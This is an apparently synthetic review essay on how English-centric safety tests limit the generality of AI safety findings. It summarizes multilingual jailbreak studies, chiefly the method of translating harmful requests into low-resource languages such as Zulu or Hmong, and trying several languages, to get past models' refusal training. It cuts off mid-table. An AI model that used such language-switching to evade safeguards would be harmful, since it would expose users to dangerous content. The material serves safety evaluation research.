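# English-Centric Models and Tests as a Limit on the Generality of AI Safety Findings

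## What safety experiments sample

A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of text how writing usually continues. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models of this kind. AI safety researchers study, mostly by experiment, whether these models behave in harmful ways. For example, they test whether a model will explain to a stranger how to build a weapon, or whether it tells users what they want to hear, which is called sycophancy. A safety finding is a result of this work, such as "models refuse harmful requests" or "training reduces sycophancy".

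Most of these experiments use English prompts, and many of the best known use models from a few companies in North America and Europe. Such models are called Western-developed, as opposed to Chinese-developed. Both terms refer to where the company is based, not to the language a user writes in. Tests and models are English-centric if they were built, trained or tested mainly in English. The generality of a safety finding is how far it holds beyond the prompts, languages and models in the original experiment. Researchers agree that the experiments lean towards English but disagree about how much this matters.

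### From a prompt to a percentage

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports an early and much-copied experiment. The researchers collected 315 harmful requests in English, 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from a collection that Anthropic had published. Native speakers translated the requests into nine other languages, including Chinese and Javanese, and a second group of native speakers checked a sample of the translations. The researchers sent every prompt to two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 (then used in ChatGPT) and GPT-4, with the randomness setting at zero to keep the answers consistent. They translated the answers back into English with Google Translate, and GPT-4 then classified each one as safe, unsafe or invalid.

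An answer counted as safe if it contained nothing harmful or if the model declined to help, which is a refusal. It counted as unsafe if it gave the harmful content. Off-target answers, which neither refuse nor help because they are irrelevant or incoherent, counted as invalid. The unsafe-answer rate is the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer. Many papers call this the attack success rate or the jailbreak success rate. The language gap is the difference between a model's safety in English and in another language.

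A judge model is a language model that labels models' answers, as GPT-4 did here. Because GPT-4 labeled its own answers as well as GPT-3.5's, it helps that Deng and colleagues also had people label a smaller trial set. Agreement between the people and the judge was 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

They also ran everything twice. The first run used the plain requests, to represent an ordinary user who happens to write in Thai. The second added a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, to represent a deliberate attacker. Other experiments test for the opposite fault, over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request because it looks harmful.

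The method has changed little since 2023, though the scale has changed. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) has 670 prompts in English and 2,680 across four languages. It tests fourteen models on them, uses GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, and reports an average safety score for each model instead of an unsafe-answer rate.

Models learn to read and write many languages from their initial training text, and developers teach them to refuse harmful requests later, in safety training. In a common version of safety training, the developer shows the model a harmful request with a preferred answer and a rejected one, and adjusts the model to make the preferred answer more likely. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, built more than 4,000 such sets for each of twelve European languages, always with a refusal as the preferred answer. Most developers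 have had far less safety training data in languages other than English. The problem Deng and colleagues identified is that models learn many languages in the first stage, but their refusal training in the second is mainly in English. A model may therefore understand a harmful request in a language in which it has had almost no refusal training.

### Two samples, one claim

Every experiment of this kind tests a sample of models on a sample of the prompts people might type. When researchers then write that "language models" behave in a certain way, their claim also covers models and prompts that the experiment did not include.

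Researchers usually try to make the first sample more reliable by enlarging it, but this helps less than it seems to. If a model gives unsafe answers to a share *p* of *n* prompts, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a rate of 5% on 315 prompts, that is about 2.4 percentage points either way. With ten times as many prompts, it falls below one point. But the formula applies only if the new prompts come from the same pool as the old ones, so ten thousand more English prompts would make the estimate of the English rate more precise without reducing the uncertainty about the rate in Hausa.

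The second sample, the models tested, is not drawn at random, so no statistical formula shows how far the results generalize to other models. Deng and colleagues tested two models from one company, but their title refers to large language models in general, as titles in this field do. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to using language models in psychology, warns that findings on GPT-4 do not automatically carry over to Llama or Claude, because differences in design and training can lead models to behave differently on the same task. It adds that results often do not hold when the prompt is reworded, so generalization is already a problem within a single language.

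Practical constraints decide which models safety experiments include. Companies publish the parameters of open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, Mistral's models and Alibaba's Qwen, so anyone can download and run them. Closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, run only on their makers' terms, and outsiders send prompts and get answers back. Researchers who want to look inside a model or retrain it need an open-weight one, so much of what the field knows about the inner workings of refusal comes from open-weight models, while the products most people use are often closed.

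### What "low-resource" means

Papers on the language gap nearly always group languages by how much training text is available. The most common measure is a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most developers draw on. Deng and colleagues classify a language as high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource from 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) reports that English made up 46.3% of the archive in 2021, followed by Russian at 6.0% and Chinese at 5.3%. English has a similar share of websites. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts it at 49.5% in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0%.

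An older scheme, from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), sorts some 2,500 languages into six classes by how much plain text and labelled data they have. Labelled data is text that somebody has annotated for a particular task. The scheme measures plain text by the number of Wikipedia pages and labelled data by the holdings of two large catalogues. Languages in class 0, "The Left-Behinds", have practically neither, while those in class 5, "The Winners", have plenty of both. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) groups classes 0 to 2 as low-resource, class 3 as medium, and classes 4 and 5 as high.

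The two schemes often disagree. Arabic and Hindi are high-resource in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* but only medium-resource by Common Crawl share in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026). Deng and colleagues classed Bengali as low-resource in 2023, but its share has since risen above the 0.1% threshold. Swahili is low-resource by its share of the web, but Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) treat it as an intermediate case in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* because a wider range of data is available for it than for Hausa. Two papers can therefore report averages for "low-resource languages" that cover different languages.

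A language can have many speakers and still be called low-resource. Mustafa and Wu (2026) note in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* that Bengali has about 230 million native speakers. They prefer to split the term "low-resource" into three kinds of scarcity: too little text, too few tests, and too few institutions able to build the tests. A language can be very short of one of these and have enough of another.

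### Counting the languages

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest count of the languages that safety researchers study. Yong, Ermis and colleagues searched the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main family of meetings for research on language technology, and found nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. They annotated the papers by hand, excluded the 28% that were unrelated to the safety of language models, and recorded which languages each of the others covered.

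| Year | English-only papers | Papers covering other languages | English-only share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 77% |

Yong and colleagues describe a widening gap, which grew in absolute numbers from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024. The field also grew more than twentyfold, and the English-only shares in the last column, calculated from their counts, look steadier. The early years have too few papers for their shares to mean much, but since 2023 about three in four papers have been English-only.

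Researchers studied English nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. Most other languages appear in papers that cover many languages at once. Afrikaans, for instance, appears in a single paper that covers about thirty. A study that broad can report a rate for each language, but it leaves researchers little room to explain the rate or check whether the prompts made sense to an Afrikaans speaker.

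The word "English" never appears in 50.6% of English-only papers, whereas every paper on another language names the language it studied. The linguist Emily Bender has long urged researchers to state their language even when it is English. Without that information, someone who reads "the model refused 98% of harmful requests" has to track down the dataset to learn that the result is about English. A paper can state its limits in a paragraph. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), a study in English and Arabic, says that it tested only a subset of the available models and that its results may not extend to languages with other structures or cultural settings.

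The survey covers only ACL venues and leaves out the big machine-learning conferences, where much safety work appears. Yong and colleagues chose the ACL venues because they expected the most linguistic variety there, so the true share of English in safety research may well be higher. The keyword search could instead overstate the share of English, since it can miss papers on hate speech in Nepali or Bulgarian that don't use the word "safety" in their abstracts. The count also stops at 2024, before most of the models now in use existed. The annotations look reliable, since agreement between two people labelling the same papers averaged between 0.80 and 0.96, depending on the question.

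*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi et al., 2024) collects 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024 and found through public suggestions and by following references from paper to paper. Of these, 113 (78.5%) are in English only. Ten are in Chinese only, and one each is in Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French. The other 16 combine English with other languages. The English-only share is close to the roughly 78% of papers in the ACL survey over its five years, although the two counts were made by quite different methods. English makes up about half of the web, so safety datasets are much more heavily English than the text the models learn from.

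That 78.5% includes the well-known tests. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) lists XSTest and OR-Bench for over-refusal, JailbreakBench for jailbreaks and ToxicChat for moderation, all of them English-centric. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their entries from earlier ones, so English prompts from 2022 are reused to test newer models.

### Inside the other fifth

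The total of 144 is already out of date. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Several other 2026 reviews look specifically at work beyond English. Because they set out to find such work, they don't show whether English's share has fallen, but they give a good picture of what the non-English work contains.

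Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, examined 43 papers from June 2021 to June 2025. The datasets together cover 111 languages, but very unevenly. Chinese appears in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, while Burmese and Tagalog appear in one each. For each language class defined by Joshi and colleagues, the last column of the table below gives the share of these datasets that include at least one language in that class.

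| Class | Examples | Languages | Speakers | Datasets with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, The Winners | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion | 89.7% |
| 4, The Underdogs | Russian, Korean, Dutch | 18 | 1.6 billion | 69.2% |
| 3, The Rising Stars | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion | 48.7% |
| 2, The Hopefuls | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million | 28.2% |
| 1, The Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion | 20.5% |
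| 0, The Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | 7.7% |

A dataset counts toward a class's row if it covers just one language in that class, so even the 7.7% overstates coverage of the bottom class, where over two thousand languages share a few datasets.

Mustafa and Wu examined 27 safety benchmarks from 2019 to 2026 and found that only 7 focus mainly on low-resource languages, whereas 9 of the 10 general-ability benchmarks they included for comparison do. Researchers can evidently collect material in these languages, but safety researchers have mostly not tried. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) narrowed about 1,500 records to 50 relevant studies and noted that African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than the languages of other multilingual regions.

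Much of the non-English safety data that does exist started out in English. The usual method is to translate an English prompt into another language. A localised prompt also moves the scenario to another country's institutions, places and laws. Translation scales well. PolyGuard, the largest multilingual safety training dataset that Mustafa and Wu came across, has 1.91 million samples, 77% of them machine-translated. Only 8 of their 37 benchmarks consist entirely of text written by native speakers. A translated test can show whether a model still refuses an English speaker's idea of a harmful request when the language changes. It can't show how the model handles harms that no English speaker thought to write down.

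The total size of a multilingual test set can give a misleading picture of how well it covers any one language. According to *BabelSafe* (2026), PolyGuardPrompts has 29,000 samples in 17 languages and XSafety has 28,000 in 10, far more than MultiJail's 315 requests. Onuoha and colleagues examined 20 datasets with material in Hausa, Swahili or French, looking at each language separately. They write that a collection advertising 14 languages and 20,000 examples may contain only a few hundred machine-translated prompts in a particular language, checked by one person. In one project that used the same process for Hausa and Swahili, the Swahili translations met the project's own quality standard and the Hausa ones did not. For self-harm and sexual content, they found no data by native writers in Hausa or Swahili.

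The sample of models gets less scrutiny than the sample of languages. In the review by Krasnodębska and colleagues, 51% of studies compared open-weight with closed models, 44% used open-weight models almost exclusively, and 5% tested only closed models. Test development is also concentrated in the United States. In the count by Röttger and colleagues, sixteen of the twenty organisations that produced the most datasets are American, and the other four are in Italy, Britain, Hong Kong and mainland China.

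Companies run their own tests, which might fill some of the gaps, but they publish little about them. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 top-ranked models whose makers had released a technical report. Twenty of them supported a wide range of languages, but the reports for only five described safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers looking for failures) in several languages. The review of datasets found a similar lack of published evidence for an earlier group of 29 leading model releases, as of July 2024. Thirteen came with no safety results, and 11 of the other 16 relied on test data that the company kept private, so outsiders cannot inspect the prompts in any language.

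## Four views of how far English findings reach

Few people publish safety tests in other languages, so anyone who relies on an English finding elsewhere is partly guessing how far it holds. Researchers take four main views on this question. The coverage view is that an English test gives no evidence about the people it leaves out. The transfer view is that models learn safety largely once, for all languages, so English findings carry over as models get better at other languages. The localisation view is that harms differ from country to country, so translating English prompts is the wrong test. The developer view is that which company made the model matters more than which language the user writes in. Researchers don't use these labels themselves, and many would accept parts of several views.

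### The coverage view: people a test leaves out

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, makes the fullest case for the coverage view. Gaikwad, an independent researcher in Bengaluru, accepts that automated red-teaming finds more failures on standard benchmarks than human testers do, faster and more cheaply, but rejects the conclusion some people draw that the humans are becoming dispensable. Every benchmark is based on a threat model, meaning the harms, attacks and settings its makers chose to test. A program can search that list better than people can, but it is very unlikely to add a harm the makers left out, because spotting one usually takes someone who knows a place where it occurs. The makers mostly write in English and work in a few countries, so Gaikwad expects the missing harms to cluster in other languages and outside the West.

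The argument uses an analogy with medicine. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, a rule it first defended as protective. During that time, the data on doses, benefits and side effects came mostly from men. Even trials that were sound for men could provide almost no information about women.

Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, are a more recent case. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen almost three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. Other researchers had documented the effect in 2005, but no fix had followed.

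Gaikwad calls this pattern the internal-validity trap and finds it in cryptography too. In 1993 the computer scientist Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines. Almost all of it came from faulty implementation and human procedures, and hardly any from flaws in the mathematics that cryptographers had been testing. Researchers with other backgrounds later found new kinds of attack, such as working out a secret key from the time or electric current a chip uses. Gaikwad therefore wants benchmark makers to state which languages and legal systems they omit, and funders to budget regularly for non-Western evaluation. The FDA's 1993 guideline similarly made including women in clinical trials a standing expectation.

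Gaikwad partly accepts the objection that companies patch harms as users report them, and credits this patching with some of the improvement since 2023. But the databases that record AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so a company may never hear of a harm if the victims cannot get it into those records.

Gaikwad names three results that would count against the argument. An automated attacker working from an English-centric list might find local, non-Western harms as often as local evaluators do. The harms that English tests miss might be spread evenly across languages and legal systems. Or incident reports might show no skew by language or access, with companies absorbing non-English harms as fast as English ones.

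As a first check on whether the misses fall evenly, Gaikwad ran an experiment that takes about two hours on a laptop, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests in English. Gaikwad used a translation program to put them into five other languages and sent all the versions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. A second small model labelled the answers safe or unsafe. Gaikwad then dropped the 25 copyright requests because they turned out to measure ability instead of safety. The model would reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones. The table gives the number of unsafe answers to the remaining 75 requests, calculated from Gaikwad's percentages.

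| Language | 50 standard requests | 25 requests with a background passage | All 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Outside English, that makes 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts, or 9.3%. If the true rates were equal, a split this lopsided would occur about 0.13% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, though, because the 375 prompts are the same 75 requests in five languages, and a request that gets an unsafe answer in Hindi may well get one in Bengali for the same reason. Most of the difference also comes from the 25 requests with a background passage. On the standard requests alone, the counts are 11 in 250 outside English and 0 in 50 in English. The same calculation then gives about 13%, which is weak evidence of any difference.

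Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof and acknowledges its other limits. It covers one model, and no Yoruba speaker has checked the six answers behind the 24% rate for Yoruba requests with a background passage. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of language from that of translation or labelling errors.

The larger problem is that the experiment doesn't test the main claim. Every request in it was already on an English list, so the result covers refusal in other languages, not harms missing from the list. For evidence on those harms, Gaikwad relies on other work, such as UbuntuGuard, a test built on queries from 155 African experts, which found that English-centric benchmarks overstate how safe models are in practice. Gaikwad also cites a rise of up to 195% in safety failures, but that figure compares long conversations in other languages with single questions in English,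 so the rise can't be attributed to language alone.

Yong and colleagues describe an "implicit assumption of universality" in English-only research and show how an average can hide a bad result. Vicuna, an open model from 2023, had an average harmlessness score of 69 out of 100 across ten languages, but it scored between 83 and 94 in the five European languages and 18 in Bengali. Testing only the European languages would have missed the low Bengali score.

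A lack of evidence that a model is safe in a language is not evidence that it is dangerous. Plenty of drugs work the same way in women and men, and a pharmacologist who knows how a drug acts can infer something about its effects on patients who were not in the trial. Whether we can infer anything about Bengali from English findings depends on whether anyone understands how models refuse requests as well as pharmacologists understand such drugs.

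### The transfer view: safety learned once

No named author seems to defend the transfer view as a whole. The case for it comes from the results of several groups, most of which draw narrower conclusions.

Much of what a model learns ends up in internal representations that its languages share. Suppose a developer trains a model, in English, to refuse requests for help with poisoning someone. If the training attaches the refusal to the idea of poisoning and not to the English words, the model should also refuse the same request in Thai. If it doesn't, its Thai is probably too poor to represent the idea clearly. Its safety in Thai should then improve as its Thai improves, even without safety training in Thai.

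There is direct evidence that languages share some of a model's safety mechanisms. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, identified a "refusal direction" in a model's internal activations that separates harmful from harmless requests and influences whether the model refuses. The direction they extracted from English prompts also controlled refusal in other languages. *One Anchor for All* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, comes closest to defending the transfer view outright. It reports that safety tuning with only English data, applied only to neurons that the languages share, also improved safety in languages outside the tuning data. According to *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), a model that answers a harmful request often still contains the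 information that the request is harmful. If that is right, the model has most of what it needs to refuse and fails only at the last step, acting on that information.

The transfer view also explains why the language gap has nearly closed in some recent models. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on harmful requests in 60 languages. The two best, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B, gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of the translated requests. If every capable model did this well, testers could learn most of what they need from safety tests in English and a general test of how well the model knows each language.

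The argument's doubtful assumption is that models get better at refusing harmful requests as they get better at understanding them. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models generally fail less often in African languages than older ones from the same company, which fits that assumption. But on one set of Amharic prompts, xAI's Grok 4.3 gave far fewer off-target answers than Grok 3 and slightly more harmful ones. It apparently understood more of the requests and helped with some of them.

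The transfer view's own sources also suggest limits to it. Wang and colleagues warn that their result may not extend to languages with very little data. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) makes this its main objection to their work, because the languages they chose differ widely in type but few are short of text. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that refusal training in English alone carries over unevenly to other languages.

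### The localisation view: different harms in different countries

Under the transfer view, the question is whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in another language. People who hold the localisation view think this leaves out the main difficulty, which is that the harmful requests themselves differ between languages.

In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the example of *jeonse*, a Korean arrangement in which a tenant hands the landlord a large lump-sum deposit. Fraudsters target these deposits, and translating a list of harms written for English speakers would never turn up this kind of fraud. For each of ten countries, Choi and colleagues drew up fifty kinds of harm. Half are the same for every country, and half come from that country's own laws, institutions and social problems. Two native speakers per country ranked the candidates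 and chose the final ones.

A second set of prompts in the same benchmark consists of innocent requests with a detail that would cause offence or legal trouble locally. A user might be planning to give chrysanthemums as a thank-you present in France, where they signify death, or to write name tags in red ink in South Korea. A good answer helps with the task and mentions the problem rather than refusing, so a refusal rate cannot measure whether a model answers well in any language.

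Yong and colleagues point out that in parts of South-East Asia "banana" is an insult for people of Asian descent whom the speaker accuses of taking on Western values. A model could refuse every harmful request it recognises and still miss this insult. Proponents of the localisation view therefore reply to the transfer view that a shared refusal mechanism helps only with harms the model can recognise, and that recognising local harms takes local knowledge. Neuwinger and colleagues accept that safety carries over between languages to some extent, but expect this to help least with harms specific to a culture. They suggest treating safety as a combination of model, language and culture.

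One way to check the localisation view is to see whether localised prompts get more unsafe answers than translated ones. The results conflict. Akinode and colleagues found more failures on prompts set in African contexts, and *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean benchmark that includes images, reports that culturally grounded prompts expose weaknesses that translated tests often miss. But in the main test by Neuwinger and colleagues, seven of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers on average to localised requests than to translated ones. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) also found that moving a scenario from the United States to Korea tended to lower the risk.

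The mixed results are compatible with the localisation view, which requires only that translated prompts be a poor guide to local ones, whether models do better or worse on the local ones. They are a bigger problem for Gaikwad's suggestion that 9.3% is a lower bound, which assumes that models do worse on localised prompts.

Localised tests also make countries harder to compare, because a higher rate in one country may mean only that its prompts were harder. Choi and colleagues tested one main language per country and say they cannot separate the effect of the language from the effect of the country.

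### The developer view: companies before languages

People who hold the developer view expect a company's decisions about its model to matter more than the user's language. The company decides which requests the model should refuse, how much to spend on safety data in Bengali, and how much over-refusal to accept, and then offers the same model to everyone. On this view, the finding "language models refuse harmful requests" is less likely to hold across models from different companies than across languages.

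*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest statement of the view that safety gaps between languages depend on the model family. Zhang and colleagues tested 61 configurations of models from five companies in ten languages, where a configuration is a model with particular settings, such as how much randomness goes into its answers. They found that 22 configurations failed most often in English, including every configuration of xAI's Grok and of the Chinese-developed DeepSeek. The usual pattern, with English safest, held for some companies' models and reversed for others. They call the reversal "family-specific", and averaging the language gap across all models would have hidden it.

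The averages from Choi and colleagues appear to favor the developer view even more strongly, but they understate the differences between countries. Averaged over countries, the unsafe-answer rate ran from 2.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 98.8% for Mistral Large 3. Averaged over models, it ran from 34.5% for the United States to 57.0% for the United Arab Emirates. Some of the models fail almost everywhere and some almost nowhere, and including them in each country's average makes the countries look more alike. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave unsafe answers to 29.1% of the American prompts and 80.0% of the Emirati ones. The developer matters a great deal to someone choosing a model, but a user in Dubai who has already chosen Gemini 3 Flash would care more about the gap between countries.

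Models also seem to keep something like a character across languages. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, asked eight models for moral judgements on short stories in six languages and compared the patterns of their answers. In 39 of 48 cases, a model's pattern in one language most closely matched its own pattern in another language, compared with about 5 expected by chance. The number fell to 15 when the models answered in their own words instead of choosing between statements, so the effect depends partly on how the researchers asked the question.

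On this view, the value of English tests depends on whether models rank in the same order of safety in other languages. If they do, an English test can still identify the safest model, even if its percentages are wrong for those languages. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) reports a case where the order changed. People working in English judged Mistral's Pixtral Large more harmful than Alibaba's Qwen Omni, while people working in Spanish judged Qwen Omni more harmful.

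"Developer" may also be too broad a category. According to *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-Next is much safer than the company's earlier Qwen3 and Qwen2.5. Differences like this suggest that findings apply only to particular models and do not carry over when a company releases a new one.

### Where the views part

The table shows what to expect under each view on the questions where the views disagree. The coverage view often gives no forecast, because under that view nobody knows the answer before testing.

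| Question | Coverage | Transfer | Localisation | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is refusal still weaker in low-resource languages? | Nobody can say for languages without tests | Less and less, as models learn those languages | Translated prompts cannot settle it | In some companies' models; in others the gap is absent or reversed |
| What do the measured gaps measure? | Failures on harms that the test's makers thought of | Mostly poor understanding, so many off-target answers | How models handle English scenarios in translation | Each company's training choices |
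| Does refusal work the same way inside the model in every language? | Results for some languages do not settle it for the rest | Yes | Perhaps, but it misses harms the model does not recognise | It may differ from model to model |
| Are harms the same in every country? | No, and local evaluators will find missing ones | Alike enough for a general idea of harm to cover most of them | No, so translated scores predict local ones badly | Countries differ less than models do |
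| Do findings on sycophancy, values and agents carry over? | Unknown without tests | Yes, wherever the model knows the language well | Least of all for values | Each model keeps its own pattern across languages |
| Do findings on Western-developed models hold for Chinese-developed ones? | Unknown without tests | Largely, if their makers train them to refuse in a similar way | They will differ most on local subjects, such as Chinese politics | Often not, and Chinese-developed models will also differ from one another |

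Some results will fit more than one view. For example, Qwen3.5 should have a language gap near zero under both the transfer view and the developer view. To tell these two views apart, researchers need models that are equally capable in a language but come from companies that put different amounts of effort into safety in that language. The models' language gaps should be about the same size if the transfer view is right, but smaller in the models whose developers put in more effort if the developer view is right.

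## Whether refusal is still weaker in low-resource languages

In 2023, refusal was clearly weaker in languages with little training text. That October, two independent groups found that OpenAI's models refused almost every harmful request in English but fewer in these languages. Other researchers have cited both results since, often without the details that explain the numbers. Several groups have run similar tests on newer models, with conflicting results. Some found almost no language gap in most leading models, while one found that translating a request still turns between a fifth and nearly half of a model's safe answers into unsafe ones.

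### What the 79% counts

The best-known number on this subject is the 79% in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach of Brown University used Google Translate to put AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful English instructions, into twelve languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4 as plain requests and translated the answers back into English. People then sorted the answers by hand as harmful, refused or unclear. Most of the unclear answers were what other researchers call off-target. The table gives the results for English and eight of the twelve languages. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out the off-target answers.

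| Language | Unsafe | Refused | Off-target | Unsafe share of on-target answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% | 76% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% | 49% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% | 86% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% | 47% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% | 14% |
| Thai | 10.4% | 86.0% | 3.7% | 11% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% | 7% |
| Chinese | 2.7% | 96.0% | 1.4% | 3% |
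| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 1% |

The 79% figure is the share of requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. It describes an attacker who tries all four languages and keeps whichever answer is useful. Counted the same way, the four medium-resource languages gave 22% and the four high-resource ones 11%. No single language came near 79%, but requests in just one of the low-resource languages still got a harmful answer 35% of the time on average, far above the 1% in English.

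If success in one language had been independent of success in the others, trying all four would have worked on about 84% of the requests. The real figure is only a little lower, so a request that got through in Zulu was not much more likely than other requests to get through in Hmong. Success probably depended a good deal on how each translation came out, and GPT-4 does not seem to have had a fixed list of topics that it failed to recognise outside English.

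The off-target answers matter as much as the unsafe ones. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to Guarani requests almost as rarely as to Bengali ones, but it refused 81% of the Bengali requests and 18% of the Guarani ones. Two thirds of its Guarani answers were off-target. Often it just named the language or translated the request into English, and sometimes it repeated itself or misread a word, taking the "script" in a request about hacking to be a script for a play. The Brown researchers did not establish whether the machine translation or GPT-4's weakness in Guarani caused these failures.

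### Plain requests and jailbreaks in MultiJail

In the same month, Deng and colleagues published the experiment described earlier, whose 315 requests, in English and nine other languages, are known as MultiJail. People who cite it often mix up the run with plain requests and the run with an added jailbreak, though the results are very different. These are the unsafe-answer rates for the plain requests:

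| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

In English, GPT-3.5 gave two unsafe answers out of 315 and GPT-4 gave three. The main result from Deng and colleagues was that speakers of low-resource languages are about three times as likely to get harmful content as speakers of high-resource languages. Mustafa and Wu still cited this threefold gap in 2026, along with a smaller one from the S-Eval benchmark, where safety scores fell from 55.85% in Chinese to 46.15% in Swahili.

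With the jailbreak attached, GPT-3.5 gave unsafe answers to 72.1% of the English requests and 80.9% of the requests in other languages. For GPT-4 the figures were 28.3% and 40.7%. The 80.9% reported in the paper's abstract is therefore mostly due to the jailbreak, and changing the language added about nine points. The amount of text available in a language made little difference in this scenario. Deng and colleagues suspect that the jailbreak dominates the model's decision, so the language has little effect.

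They also counted how often a request worked in at least one language. For plain requests, the rate was 44.8% with GPT-3.5 and 27.3% with GPT-4. With the jailbreak, it was 99.4% and 79.05%. The last figure is unrelated to the Brown researchers' 79%.

Using machine translation instead of human translation raised GPT-3.5's average rate of unsafe responses to plain requests only from 10.2% to 11.2%, so bad translations don't explain the gap in these nine languages. Deng and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 further on multilingual safety examples that the model itself had generated, and its rate of unsafe responses to plain requests fell by 6.24 percentage points. This supports their explanation that the model lacked safety training in these languages. The extra training also made the model somewhat less useful.

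The two 2023 papers tested the same version of GPT-4 on plain requests, yet one gives an average of 35% for low-resource languages and the other 10%. The gap must come mostly from the choice of languages, because the two papers report similar results for the languages they share, despite using different requests, translators and ways of labelling answers. English is at about 1% in each, Chinese at 2.7% and 3.5%, and Bengali at 13.3% and 12.7%. Deng and colleagues used Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which have far more speakers than Hmong, Guarani or Scots Gaelic, three of the languages in the other paper.

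### Thirteen newer models on the same requests

The fullest repetition of MultiJail is in an appendix to the paper on South Korea by Lee and colleagues at Scale AI, an American data company, and the Korea AI Safety Institute. They collected 81,900 answers from thirteen models in the ten original languages. The unsafe-answer rate was 24.5% in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2% in the high-resource group, which they defined to include English. The table shows the difference for each model, where a positive number means the model was less safe in the low-resource languages.

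| Model | Company | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | Meta | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5-7.8B | LG | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | +2.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Google | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | +0.04 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | −0.1 |
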